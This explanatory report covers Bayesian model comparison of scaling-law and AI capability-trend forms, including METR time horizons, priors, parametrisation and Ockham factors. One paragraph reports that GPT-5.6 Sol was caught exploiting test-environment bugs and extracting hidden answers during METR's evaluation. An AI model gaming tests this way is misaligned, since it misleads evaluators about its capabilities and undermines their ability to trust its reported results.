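# How priors and parametrisation affect the Bayesian comparison of scaling-law forms

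## Scaling laws and Bayesian model comparison

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a measure of AI performance and a quantity that grows, such as training compute, the amount of training data, model size or the calendar date. Researchers fit a curve to past results and extend it to larger scales or later years. Several families of curves usually pass close to the same points. A power law, a curve that levels off and a curve with a bend can look almost identical over the observed range and diverge soon after it. Bayesian model comparison is one way to choose among the families, or to divide belief among them. It scores each family by the probability it assigned to the observed data, and the score depends partly on assumptions the analyst made before seeing those data.

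### Two kinds of curve

One kind of scaling law concerns training. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its *loss* is the average penalty for giving low probability to the piece that really came next. Researchers train a series of models, record the final loss of each, and plot it against compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), data or model size. The error rate on a test can take the place of the loss. The simplest form is a power law,

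$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b},$$

where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are the parameters to fit. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b log C, a straight line on log-log axes. With b = 0.05 (an invented value), ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, so every tenfold increase takes off 11%. Adding a constant, L = E + aC^(−b), gives a saturating form: the loss approaches the floor E and never passes it.

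The other kind plots a capability against the date on which developers released each model. Growth by a constant factor per year is exponential,

$$H(t) = H_0\,2^{t/d},$$

with H₀ the starting level and d the doubling time. This is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is an ordinary calendar. The two kinds connect. If performance follows a power law in compute, and compute itself grows exponentially over the years, then performance grows exponentially over the years too. But a date causes nothing. It stands in for compute, data, better algorithms and money all at once, and the trend can change whenever one of those does.

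The prior can affect a Bayesian comparison more for capability trends than for scaling laws, because the trend data are sparser and noisier. A laboratory can train dozens of small models under controlled conditions and measure their losses with little noise, whereas a capability trend has one point per notable model, each with wide error bars. Researchers also can't go back and generate more points for past years.

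### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known capability trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. When an AI agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a task that takes humans two hours, it usually finishes much faster than they do.

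METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times it uses estimates. The AI agent then makes six independent runs at every task, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the successes and failures. In terms of the logarithm of task length, the probability of success is

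$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. At t = h the probability is one half. The same two parameters also fix the 80% horizon, at h × 4^(−1/β), so it is not an independent measurement. And a time horizon is already the output of one fit before anybody draws a trend through it.

The table gives values for some leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 release of its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite, before METR corrected a regularization mistake that March. The last row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

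| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 4.3 |
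| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5–66 h | 13 |

Measurements from this suite are much harder to use after Opus 4.6. METR warns that they are unreliable above 16 hours, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", which is a lower bound, so an analyst who enters it as exactly 16 hours may create a false slowdown in the data. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is even harder to use. METR (2026) caught the model exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden answers, and its horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scores those attempts. METR does not consider any figure in that range a reliable measure of what the model can do.

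*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a later update from METR. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Combining values from different task suites into one series needs care, because changing the tasks can change the slope. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the 228 of Time Horizon 1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate also depends on the starting date. With the newer suite, METR gets a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record since 2019 (using values from the earlier suite for the oldest models) and 89 days from 2024 onward. Whether that pattern is a real change of shape is disputed.

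The slope is still more certain than the individual points. One of the original paper's main authors, in a note published by METR, puts the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction and admits to having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human task times in several ways. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

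An error that grows with task length, by contrast, can tilt or bend the line, so it is the main concern when comparing a straight trend with a bent one. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the author acknowledges in a note that consistently misjudging long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Even a well-chosen curve for METR's measure describes only horizons on METR's tasks, which do not carry over directly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a critique of such trends, uses company data to estimate the 80% horizon on real internal tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. It puts benchmark-based estimates at 41 and 33 times those figures, respectively.

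### The Bayesian quantities

The definitions here follow Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*. One invented case runs through them. An analyst has data y and two forms. Form A is rigid and allows only two curves. Form B is flexible and allows ten. (Real forms allow infinitely many, which turns the sums below into integrals.)

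The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if one particular curve is right. For n measurements with independent, normally distributed errors it is a product,

$$\ell(y \mid \theta, M) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} N\big(y_i;\, f_M(x_i, \theta),\, \sigma^2\big),$$

where M is the form, θ its parameters, f the curve they produce and σ the typical size of an error. Curves that run close to the points get a high likelihood. Suppose A's two curves have likelihoods of 0.010 and 0.002. B's best three have 0.012, 0.006 and 0.002, and its other seven miss the data so badly that theirs are practically zero.

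The *prior*, g(θ | M), spreads a total probability of 1 over the curves before the analyst sees the data. A flat prior on a single parameter between u and v is g(θ) = 1/(v − u). In the invented case, each of A's curves gets a probability of 1/2 and each of B's gets 1/10.

The *evidence*, or marginal likelihood, is the average of the likelihood over the prior:

$$Z_M = \int \ell(y \mid \theta, M)\, g(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta.$$

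The marginal likelihood of A is half of 0.010 plus half of 0.002, or 0.006. For B it is a tenth of 0.020, or 0.002. B's is lower because most of its prior probability is on curves that fit the data poorly. This penalty is called the Ockham factor.

The *posterior* is the updated probability of each curve within one form:

$$P(\theta \mid y, M) = \frac{\ell(y \mid \theta, M)\, g(\theta \mid M)}{Z_M}.$$

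A's better curve started at 50% and ends at 0.005/0.006, about 83%.

The *Bayes factor* compares two forms through their evidence, Z_A/Z_B, which here is 3. To get from there to the *posterior model probability* the analyst also needs a prior probability p for each form as a whole:

$$P(M \mid y) = \frac{p_M Z_M}{\sum_k p_k Z_k}.$$

With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of A gives posterior odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75% for A. With the same Bayes factor, an analyst who initially thought B four times as likely as A would give A a probability of 43%. These probabilities also depend on which forms are compared, because the sum in the denominator includes only those forms. If a third form with evidence of 0.004 is added and all three have equal prior probability, A drops from 75% to 50%, even though the evidence for A and B is unchanged.

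Llorente and colleagues also show that the choice of prior alone can put a form's evidence anywhere between its lowest and highest likelihood. If B's prior had put all its probability on B's best curve, B's evidence would be 0.012 and A's posterior probability would fall to 33%. That prior would be legitimate if the analyst had good theoretical reasons to expect that curve beforehand, but picking it after seeing the data would be cheating. The evidence for a power law is therefore defined only once a prior and an error model are specified.

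### Fit, probability and forecast

People often confuse three separate questions: which form fits best, which is most probable and which forecasts best. In the invented case, B fits best because one of its curves has the highest likelihood, 0.012, but A is more probable. We can't tell from either fact which form's forecast will be closer next year.

METR slightly conflates how well a curve fits with how stable its forecasts are when it explains its exponential trend. It reports that an exponential fits the horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve does. It then calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. But a logistic curve with a distant enough ceiling is practically an exponential over the observed range, so it can fit about as well.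 Its unstable forecasts are a good reason for caution, but they don't show that it fits poorly.

Probability and forecasting are closer relatives than they look. For data in order of time, the evidence factorises exactly:

$$Z_M = p(y_1 \mid M)\; p(y_2 \mid y_1, M)\; p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2, M) \cdots$$

The evidence measures how well a form predicts each point from the ones before it. The first few predictions depend almost entirely on the prior, and with only a dozen or so points they make up a large share of the total score. Each prediction is also only one step ahead, so a form can predict the next point well and still extrapolate badly over three years. The only direct test of extrapolation is to hide the later points, fit the form to the earlier ones and compare its predictions with the hidden points.

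A forecaster can use model averaging instead of choosing one form, weighting each form's forecast by that form's posterior probability. If A implied a horizon of 40 hours next year and B implied 200, reporting only A's forecast would ignore the 25% probability that B is right.

### Form, parametrisation and measurement scale

Three of the analyst's choices can change the result, and published work does not always distinguish them. The *form* is the family of curves, such as exponential, saturating or broken. Some authors call this the parametrisation, but this report uses that word in a narrower sense.

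The *parametrisation* is the set of coordinates in which the analyst writes one form's parameters. For example, an exponential trend can be described by its doubling time d, in days, or by its growth rate of 1/d doublings per day. Both describe the same curves, but a prior that is flat in one is not flat in the other. If the doubling time can lie anywhere from 60 to 240 days, a prior flat in doubling time puts a probability of one third on doubling faster than every 120 days. A prior flat in growth rate, over the same range of curves, puts two thirds there. The two priors therefore imply different views about AI progress, though an analyst using either might think it expresses none.

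The *measurement scale* is the scale on which the analyst expresses performance and measures errors. Suppose a curve predicts 2 minutes for GPT-4, against the 3.5 that METR measured, and 200 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, against 320. In minutes, the errors are 1.5 and 120, so the second counts 6,400 times as much as the first when squared. In logarithms, the errors correspond to factors of 1.75 and 1.6, so GPT-4's is slightly worse. The early models therefore have almost no influence on a fit in minutes, and the last few determine its slope. Changing the scale in this way changes the likelihood, whereas changing the parametrisation leaves every curve's likelihood the same and can affect the comparison only through the prior.

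### The order of work

The analyst first lists the candidate forms, since the comparison can rank only those. The analyst then chooses the measurement scale, the size of the errors, and priors on parameters whose plausible values the analyst roughly knows. Drawing random curves from the priors takes little compute and reveals implausible predictions, such as a time horizon of a century by next spring, before they affect the results. Next, the analyst computes the evidence for each form, converts it into posterior model probabilities, and makes forecasts from each form separately and from the weighted mixture. Finally, the analyst checks the results against other reasonable priors, another measurement scale, a different starting date, and later data not used in the fit. If doubling the width of one prior changes which form ranks first, the ranking depends on that prior, and the analyst should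 report this alongside the model probabilities.

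## Choosing the candidate forms

Most analysts choose from a few forms introduced in earlier papers. The same curve can appear with different letters and signs in different papers, so here y always stands for the error or loss and x for the quantity that grows. Parameters are positive, or zero in special cases, unless stated otherwise.

### Error against scale

The simplest candidate is the power law,

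$$y = a\,x^{-b},$$

where a is the error at x = 1 and b is the steepness of the line on log-log axes. A forecaster who extends it expects every tenfold increase in x to bring the same percentage improvement forever, with the error heading for zero. For a language model's loss that can't hold indefinitely, because even a perfect predictor would not know for certain which word comes next. The usual remedy is to add a floor c:

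$$y = a\,x^{-b} + c.$$

Now a tenfold increase removes a fixed percentage of the excess over c, so the visible improvement shrinks towards zero. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, call this perhaps the most commonly used form in the literature.

The floor is hard to estimate because a low floor approached slowly looks much like a high floor approached quickly. In one example, an image classifier, exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave curves that largely overlapped. Ten times the data leaves 58% of the excess over the floor with an exponent of 0.24, and 40% with an exponent of 0.40. Leaving the floor out is worse. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the fitted exponent can then easily be less than half its proper value.

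The shifted form comes from work on machine translation:

$$y = a\,(x^{-1} + d)^{b}.$$

While x is much smaller than 1/d, the shifted form is practically a power law. Beyond that, the curve levels off at a·d^b. It has three parameters, like the power law with a floor, but it approaches its floor much faster, because close to the floor the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/x whatever the value of b. With b = 0.3, ten times the data then removes about 90% of the remaining excess, compared with only 50% under the power law with a floor. The two forms can therefore give quite different forecasts when fitted to a curve that has just started to bend.

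It helps to check which shifted form a paper uses. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives one version in its text, built on (x + d), and another in a table, built on (x⁻¹ + d). The (x + d) curve starts flat and d marks where improvement begins, whereas the (x⁻¹ + d) curve starts as a power law and d marks where improvement ends.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wanted a form that could also handle the start of a learning curve, where a model has seen so little data that it is still guessing. They began by writing the error as a weighted average of the guessing level y₀ and the floor c, with the weight moving from the first to the second as x grows. Letting the ratio of the two weights follow a power law gives (y − c)/(y₀ − y) = ax^(−b). They then added an exponent α so that the new form would include the power law with a floor:

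$$\frac{y - c}{(y_0 - y)^{\alpha}} = a\,x^{-b}.$$

The larger α is, the longer the curve stays near y₀ before it falls. A toy problem with a known answer illustrates why a form needs this plateau. A simple classifier learns to separate points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, with 20% of the labels flipped at random, so no classifier can get below 20% error. The error first stays near the guessing level, then drops quickly, and finally follows a power law towards 20%. The power law with a floor was accurate only when the data from the first two stages were discarded, while the plateau form worked with or without those data.

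Far beyond the data, the plateau form gives the same kind of forecast as the power law with a floor, but the choice between them matters when the observed curve is flat. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flat stretch can mean the model has reached its floor or has not yet begun to improve. If the candidate forms allow only the first possibility, the analyst will forecast no progress with high confidence.

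The broken form of Caballero and colleagues joins several power laws smoothly end to end:

$$y = c + a\,x^{-b}\,F_1(x)\,F_2(x)\cdots F_n(x), \qquad F_i(x) = \big[\,1 + (x/e_i)^{1/s_i}\,\big]^{-s_i\Delta_i}.$$

Each of the n breaks contributes one factor F_i with three parameters: e_i is the value of x where the break occurs, Δ_i is the change in the exponent, and s_i sets how gradual that change is. Well below e_i, the factor is close to 1. Well above it, the factor is close to (x/e_i)^(−Δ_i), so the exponent becomes b + Δ_i. The form has six parameters with one break and twelve with three.

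If Δ_i is negative enough, the error rises with scale, which none of the other forms allow. Researchers do see such curves, most famously in "double descent", where the error falls, rises and falls again. But with enough breaks, the form can fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so "the curve is broken" is not a definite hypothesis until the analyst fixes the number of breaks or puts a prior on it. The forecast always continues the last segment. If that segment is rising, the predicted error rises forever, although Lee and colleagues note that real curves usually come back down.

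The table shows how these forms contain one another. The last two rows follow from rearranging the equations.

| Special case | Contained in | Parameter values |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law with a floor | c = 0 |
| Power law | Shifted form | d = 0 |
| Power law with a floor | Plateau form | α = 0 |
| Power law with a floor | Broken form | n = 0, or every Δ_i = 0 |
| Shifted form | Broken form with one break | c = 0, e = 1/d, s = 1, Δ = −b |
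| Plateau form with α = 1 | Broken form with one break | initial exponent 0, then Δ = b and s = 1/b (b from the plateau form) |

Nesting affects a Bayesian comparison in two ways. First, the larger form can always fit at least as well as its special case, so only averaging the likelihood over the prior can favour the simpler form. Second, some parameters can stop affecting the curve at the special case. If Δ is zero, the curve is the same wherever the break is and however sharp it is, so the posteriors of e and s equal their priors.

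All of these forms have a single input. When training runs vary both the number of model parameters N and the amount of data D, the most common choice is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Barkeshli and colleagues object that this form often fits significantly worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a form with three inputs.

### Capability against time

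Trends over time are easier to measure in doublings, so let u be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon H, which rises by 1 whenever the horizon doubles. All six forms in the table start from the same hypothetical present, in which the horizon is 4 hours and is doubling every four months.

| Form | Equation | Invented setting | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | u = u₀ + gt | g = 3 doublings a year | 256 h | 16,000 h |
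| Quadratic in the logarithm | u = u₀ + gt + qt² | q = 0.5 | 1,000 h | 4 million h |
| Power law in time | u = k + m(t + t₀)^p | p = 1.5, t₀ = 5 years | 380 h | 73,000 h |
| Logistic in the horizon | H = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t\*))) | t\* is today | 8 h | 8 h |
| Logistic in the logarithm | u = u_min + R/(1 + e^(−r(t − t\*))) | t\* is today, start at 1 minute | 130 h | 580 h |
| Finite-date | u = k + m/(t_s − t) | t_s is 5 years away | 4,000 h | 5 × 10¹⁸ h |

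The exponential form has a constant doubling time. The quadratic form adds one parameter, q, which changes the growth rate by 2q doublings per year every year, and it reduces to the exponential when q = 0. A negative q oddly implies that the horizon would peak and then shrink, with new leading models getting worse. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a comparison of eight trend curves, avoids this by not allowing q to be negative. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task data, also includes the quadratic form but calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

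"Power law in time" is a slightly misleading name, because the power law applies to the logarithm of the horizon, not the horizon itself. With p = 1, growth is exponential and t₀ has no effect beyond shifting the constant k. With p = 2, the form is quadratic. With p between 0 and 1, the doubling time keeps lengthening but the horizon never stops growing. No other curve in the table can produce this pattern, so an analyst who thinks progress will slow without reaching a limit needs a form like this.

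The names "logistic" and "sigmoid" are used both when the horizon itself follows a logistic curve and when its logarithm does. Both forms have a ceiling, but at different heights. If the horizon is logistic, it has reached half its ceiling at the inflection point t\*, so it can double only once more. If the logarithm is logistic, only half of the doublings have happened by then. For a horizon that has grown from 1 minute to 4 hours by t\*, a factor of 240, the ceiling is 8 hours under the first form and 960 hours, another factor of 240, under the second.

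In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted the first kind to METR's data and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. On METR's newer task suite, the leading models released shortly before and after that date had horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, which would put the ceiling at roughly four to seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as their paper, was about 12 hours, though its confidence interval starts at 5. The comparison is rough because they used values from the older suite, and they say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Still, using this form with this inflection point means predicting a ceiling that low.

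The logistic form becomes exponential only in the limit where the ceiling K and the date t\* go to infinity together. The finite-date form also becomes exponential only in the limit, as t_s goes to infinity.

A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, t_s, sounds less absurd for time horizons than for most quantities. A system that succeeded more than half the time at every task length would have no finite 50% horizon. METR's original time-horizon paper, since retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), acknowledges that a future general AI could technically have an infinite horizon. An accelerating trend can also reach infinity at a finite date. If the next doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The form gives no usable predictions for dates after t_s, so it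 can't fully describe any quantity that stays finite.

Two more candidates are made of several straight pieces. The first, a broken trend, is a straight line in u whose slope changes at a date τ. If the change is zero, the trend is exponential and τ has no effect. Epoch AI also fits the second, which has one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another for all other models, with a jump allowed between the two. Forecasting from the second candidate requires assuming which line future models will follow, and it doesn't allow for a third kind of model with its own line.

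Ge and colleagues multiply logistic curves together:

$$H = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big].$$

Here b(t) is the base model's contribution and r(t) is the contribution of reasoning, which is included only for models that use it. They prove that a simplified product of evenly spaced logistic curves grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as its components level off one by one, and finally stops. A long period of exponential growth can therefore be followed soon afterwards by a plateau. On this view, extending the exponential assumes new breakthroughs, while forecasting with the two-part product assumes there will be none.

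With the simplified product, however, the doubling time can only lengthen, because the logarithm of a logistic curve bends downwards everywhere, as does any sum of such logarithms. METR estimates a shorter doubling time for the period since 2024 than for the whole record. The version with γ₂ can fit a speed-up because its second factor equals 1 for the older models and rises only when reasoning is introduced.

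### What theory can contribute

Theory is most useful for training loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive a power law, including its exponent, from properties of the text. A model trains on P tokens (words or pieces of words). The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β), while the noise in any estimate of that link shrinks as P^(−1/2). The model can use only links that stand out from the noise, so the longest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Seeing further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that remains falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

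$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The exponents γ and β can both be estimated without fitting the scaling law. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted scaling exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The losses of small language models trained on each set were consistent with these predictions.

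The claim applies only when data, rather than model size or compute, is the bottleneck. It also assumes that the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks. In their experiments, the usable distance was only a few tens of tokens. Whether the result carries over to trillions of training tokens and contexts of more than 100,000 tokens is an open question, as they acknowledge.

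In the Wikipedia text, the link between tokens follows a broken power law, with a different exponent beyond a distance of about 32 tokens. The experiments stayed below that distance. If the same mechanism continues to operate with more data, the formula implies that the exponent of the loss should change too. The theory is therefore a reason to include a broken power law among the candidate forms, even though it derives a single power law within the tested range.

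Other derivations start from quite different assumptions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues summarise arguments that when the loss is smooth and model size is the limiting factor, the exponent is exactly 1. When the model is effectively infinite, the arguments give a much smaller exponent, inversely proportional to the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. Other work assumes that a model has to learn many separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law, and derives a power law in the loss from that.

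Barkeshli and colleagues show that loss can follow a power law even when the training data have no power-law structure. They trained small transformers (the usual architecture of language models) to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points, after checking that the network had no such structure. The loss followed a power law with a floor, and the exponents averaged 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. An exponential decay to the floor, with the same number of fitted parameters, had a squared error about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data.

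Many different arguments lead to a power law, which is a decent but not decisive reason to give it higher prior odds than an exponential approach for the training loss of a single kind of model. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and others in which carefully selecting the training data beats power-law scaling in both theory and practice. The arguments also have little bearing on error on a downstream task, which can stay at chance level long after the loss has started to fall.

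Theory adds little when the loss data are good. Suppose two forms have the same number of parameters, but one has 24 times the squared error of the other over ten data points. If the analyst estimates the error size from each fit, the best-fit likelihoods differ by a factor of 24⁵, or about 8 million, so prior odds of 5 to 1 or even 100 to 1 would make no practical difference. Theory would be far more valuable for capability trends, where data are scarce, but it offers much less guidance there.

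The best argument for exponential growth in a capability is that the capability follows a power law in compute and compute grows exponentially. It holds only while both remain true. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists forces that could change the trend. Training models to act as agents and automating AI research would more likely speed it up, while limits on the growth of compute could slow it down. Each force corresponds to a form, but none comes with an equation that fixes when the change would happen or how large it would be. A ceiling is easier to justify when the measure is the percentage of correct answers, which can't exceed 100. Time horizons have no built-in maximum, so a forecaster who wants to use a logistic curve has to argue for the ceiling separately.

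### The list as a prior

A form that is not on the list has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the data. The analyst may never have judged the form impossible, and may have left it out only because nobody thought of it or because it took too long to compute.

The METR reanalysis is an example of the latter. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends in ability, which amounts to comparing trends in the logarithm of the horizon. The author considered a line with a break but left it out, at first because the data didn't go back far enough and later, when older data were added, because the models took a long time to run. A commenter, Korenblit, then fitted it and found a break in early 2024. Under a method that weights forms by how well their mixture predicts, the broken line received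 64% of the weight against the straight line. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win", but leaving the form out had implicitly given it no weight at all.

Epoch AI's list of eight curves excludes a different set of futures. It contains one straight line, two forms made of straight lines, and five curves that accelerate smoothly. None has a ceiling, and constraints prevent the five from slowing down. The list suits the title's question of whether progress has accelerated, and Epoch AI ranks the curves by prediction error without giving them probabilities. But an analyst who gave each curve a prior probability of 1/8 would start out 62.5% sure of smooth acceleration and 100% sure that there is no ceiling.

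Giving every form the same prior probability therefore favours the kinds of behaviour that have the most forms. It is better to divide the probability first among kinds of behaviour, such as steady growth, acceleration, slowdown and a sudden change of pace, and then to split each kind's share among its forms. If each of these four kinds gets a probability of 1/4, three accelerating forms would get 1/12 each, and adding a fourth would leave the total for acceleration at 1/4.

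Nested forms need similar care, because a form can contain a special case and still give it little or no prior probability. A quadratic form with a smooth prior on q assigns zero probability to q being exactly zero, so an analyst who thinks growth may be exactly exponential has to list that form separately. Lee and colleagues build a prior for error curves by drawing random segments from the shifted and plateau forms, and they leave out the two simpler power laws as subsets of these. In their plateau form, though, the logarithm of α follows a normal distribution centred on 0 with a spread of 0.5. Whether that figure is a standard deviation or a variance, values of α below 0.2 get a probability of about 1% or less. The plateau form therefore hardly ever produces a curve close to a plain power law, although the shifted form still can.

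Their prior also rules out any further break if the observed part of a curve ends in a downward stretch. They defend this on practical grounds, since almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break and allowing for one made the predictions vague and poor. This is reasonable for a tool that has to give usable forecasts, but the error bars then leave out the possibility of a new break, which might be what worries a forecaster most. Whether past data contain any information about such breaks is a separate problem.

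The prior probability of a levelling-off form is especially contentious. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that official forecasts of solar power kept predicting that yearly installations were about to level out, while deployment kept growing at the same rate. It puts the fit by Ge and colleagues at the top of its list of such mistakes. These examples are a good reason to be wary of forecasts that repeatedly place the inflection point at the present, and so to spread the prior on t\* over many years. But they don't justify excluding the form, because a collection of failed plateau predictions leaves out the growth curves that did flatten.

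Adding more candidate forms doesn't make the analyst neutral either. The METR reanalysis also tried a form in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, and the posterior for that date barely moved from the prior. Whatever probability such a form receives, its forecast of the date comes almost entirely from the analyst's choice of prior.

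## Calculating the evidence: the Ockham factor and the width of the prior

The evidence averages the likelihood over the prior, so the width of the prior can determine the outcome of the comparison. A case with a single parameter shows how.

### One parameter

Suppose the trend is exponential with a known starting level, so the growth rate is the only unknown. The analyst gives the growth rate a flat prior from 0 to 10 doublings a year. The estimate from the data is 3 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.4.

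Knuth, Habeck and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection*, define the effective width of the likelihood as the area under it divided by its height at the peak. For a bell-shaped likelihood this is √(2π), or about 2.5, standard errors, which here comes to almost exactly 1 doubling a year. A flat prior has the same density everywhere, so the density moves outside the integral:

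$$Z = \frac{1}{w_{\text{prior}}}\int \ell(y \mid \theta)\, d\theta = \ell_{\max} \times \frac{w_{\text{likelihood}}}{w_{\text{prior}}}.$$

The last fraction, 1/10, is the Ockham factor. Growth rates far from 3 take up about nine tenths of the prior and add almost nothing to the average. If the analyst had let the growth rate lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the Ockham factor would be 1/100. The best-fitting curve would be the same, but the evidence would be ten times lower.

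With several parameters of this kind, the factors multiply, so each extra parameter has to improve the best likelihood more than tenfold to raise the evidence. Once a form fits the data as closely as possible, further parameters can only lower the evidence.

A narrower prior raises the evidence only if it covers the values that fit the data. A flat prior from 4 to 5 doublings a year is ten times narrower than the original but excludes those values, so the evidence would be about 0.6% of the peak likelihood, compared with 10% for the original prior.

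### Fit minus flexibility

The ratio of widths relies on a flat prior. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, give a version that holds for any prior and any likelihood. Solving the posterior formula for the evidence gives

$$Z = \frac{\ell(y \mid \theta)\, g(\theta)}{P(\theta \mid y)}.$$

The right-hand side has the same value at every θ that the posterior allows. Rougier and Priebe evaluate it at the fitted value θ̂, where likelihood times prior is highest, and take logarithms:

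$$\log Z = \log \ell(y \mid \hat\theta) - \log \frac{P(\hat\theta \mid y)}{g(\hat\theta)}.$$

The first term measures fit, and the second, which they call "flexibility", measures how much more probable the data made the fitted value.

We can check this with the earlier case of ten curves against two. Form B's best curve had a likelihood of 0.012, and its probability rose sixfold, from 10% to 60%, so B's evidence is 0.012/6 = 0.002. Form A's better curve had a likelihood of 0.010, and its probability rose by a factor of 1.67, from 50% to 83%, so A's evidence is 0.010/1.67 = 0.006. Both match the earlier averages.

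Flexibility depends on both the number of parameters and how tightly the prior constrains them. A form with six parameters and tight priors can be less flexible than a form with two parameters and vague priors. Rougier and Priebe therefore use "model" to mean a form together with its prior.

### A straight trend against a curved one

The quadratic form from the list of capability trends, u = u₀ + gt + qt², becomes a straight trend when q = 0. Suppose a fit to invented data gives q = 0.5 with a standard error s of 0.2. The growth rate then rises by 1 doubling per year each year, and the estimate is z = 2.5 standard errors from zero. The analyst puts a normal prior on q, centred on zero, with standard deviation τ (here a prior width, not the date of a break). The comparison depends on the ratio r = τ/s.

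If the trend is straight, the estimate of q comes from a normal distribution around zero with variance s². If the trend is curved, the true q varies with variance τ² and the measurement error adds s², so the estimate has variance s² + τ². The Bayes factor for curvature is the ratio of the two densities at the observed estimate:

$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{z^2}{2}\,\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}\right].$$

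The formula assumes that the analyst knows the size of the errors and gives u₀ and g the same wide priors in both forms. The penalties for those two parameters then cancel, so only the prior on q matters. When the two forms have no parameters in common, as with an exponential and a logistic curve written in different terms, the penalties do not cancel, and the width of every prior affects the comparison.

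The table splits the logarithm of the Bayes factor into Rougier and Priebe's two terms, each measured relative to the straight trend. The last column assumes even prior odds.

| r | τ | Fitted q | Gain in log fit | Extra flexibility | Bayes factor for curvature | Probability of curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.34 | 1.13 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 3.09 | 1.43 | 5.3 | 84% |
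| 10 | 2 | 0.495 | 3.12 | 2.34 | 2.2 | 69% |
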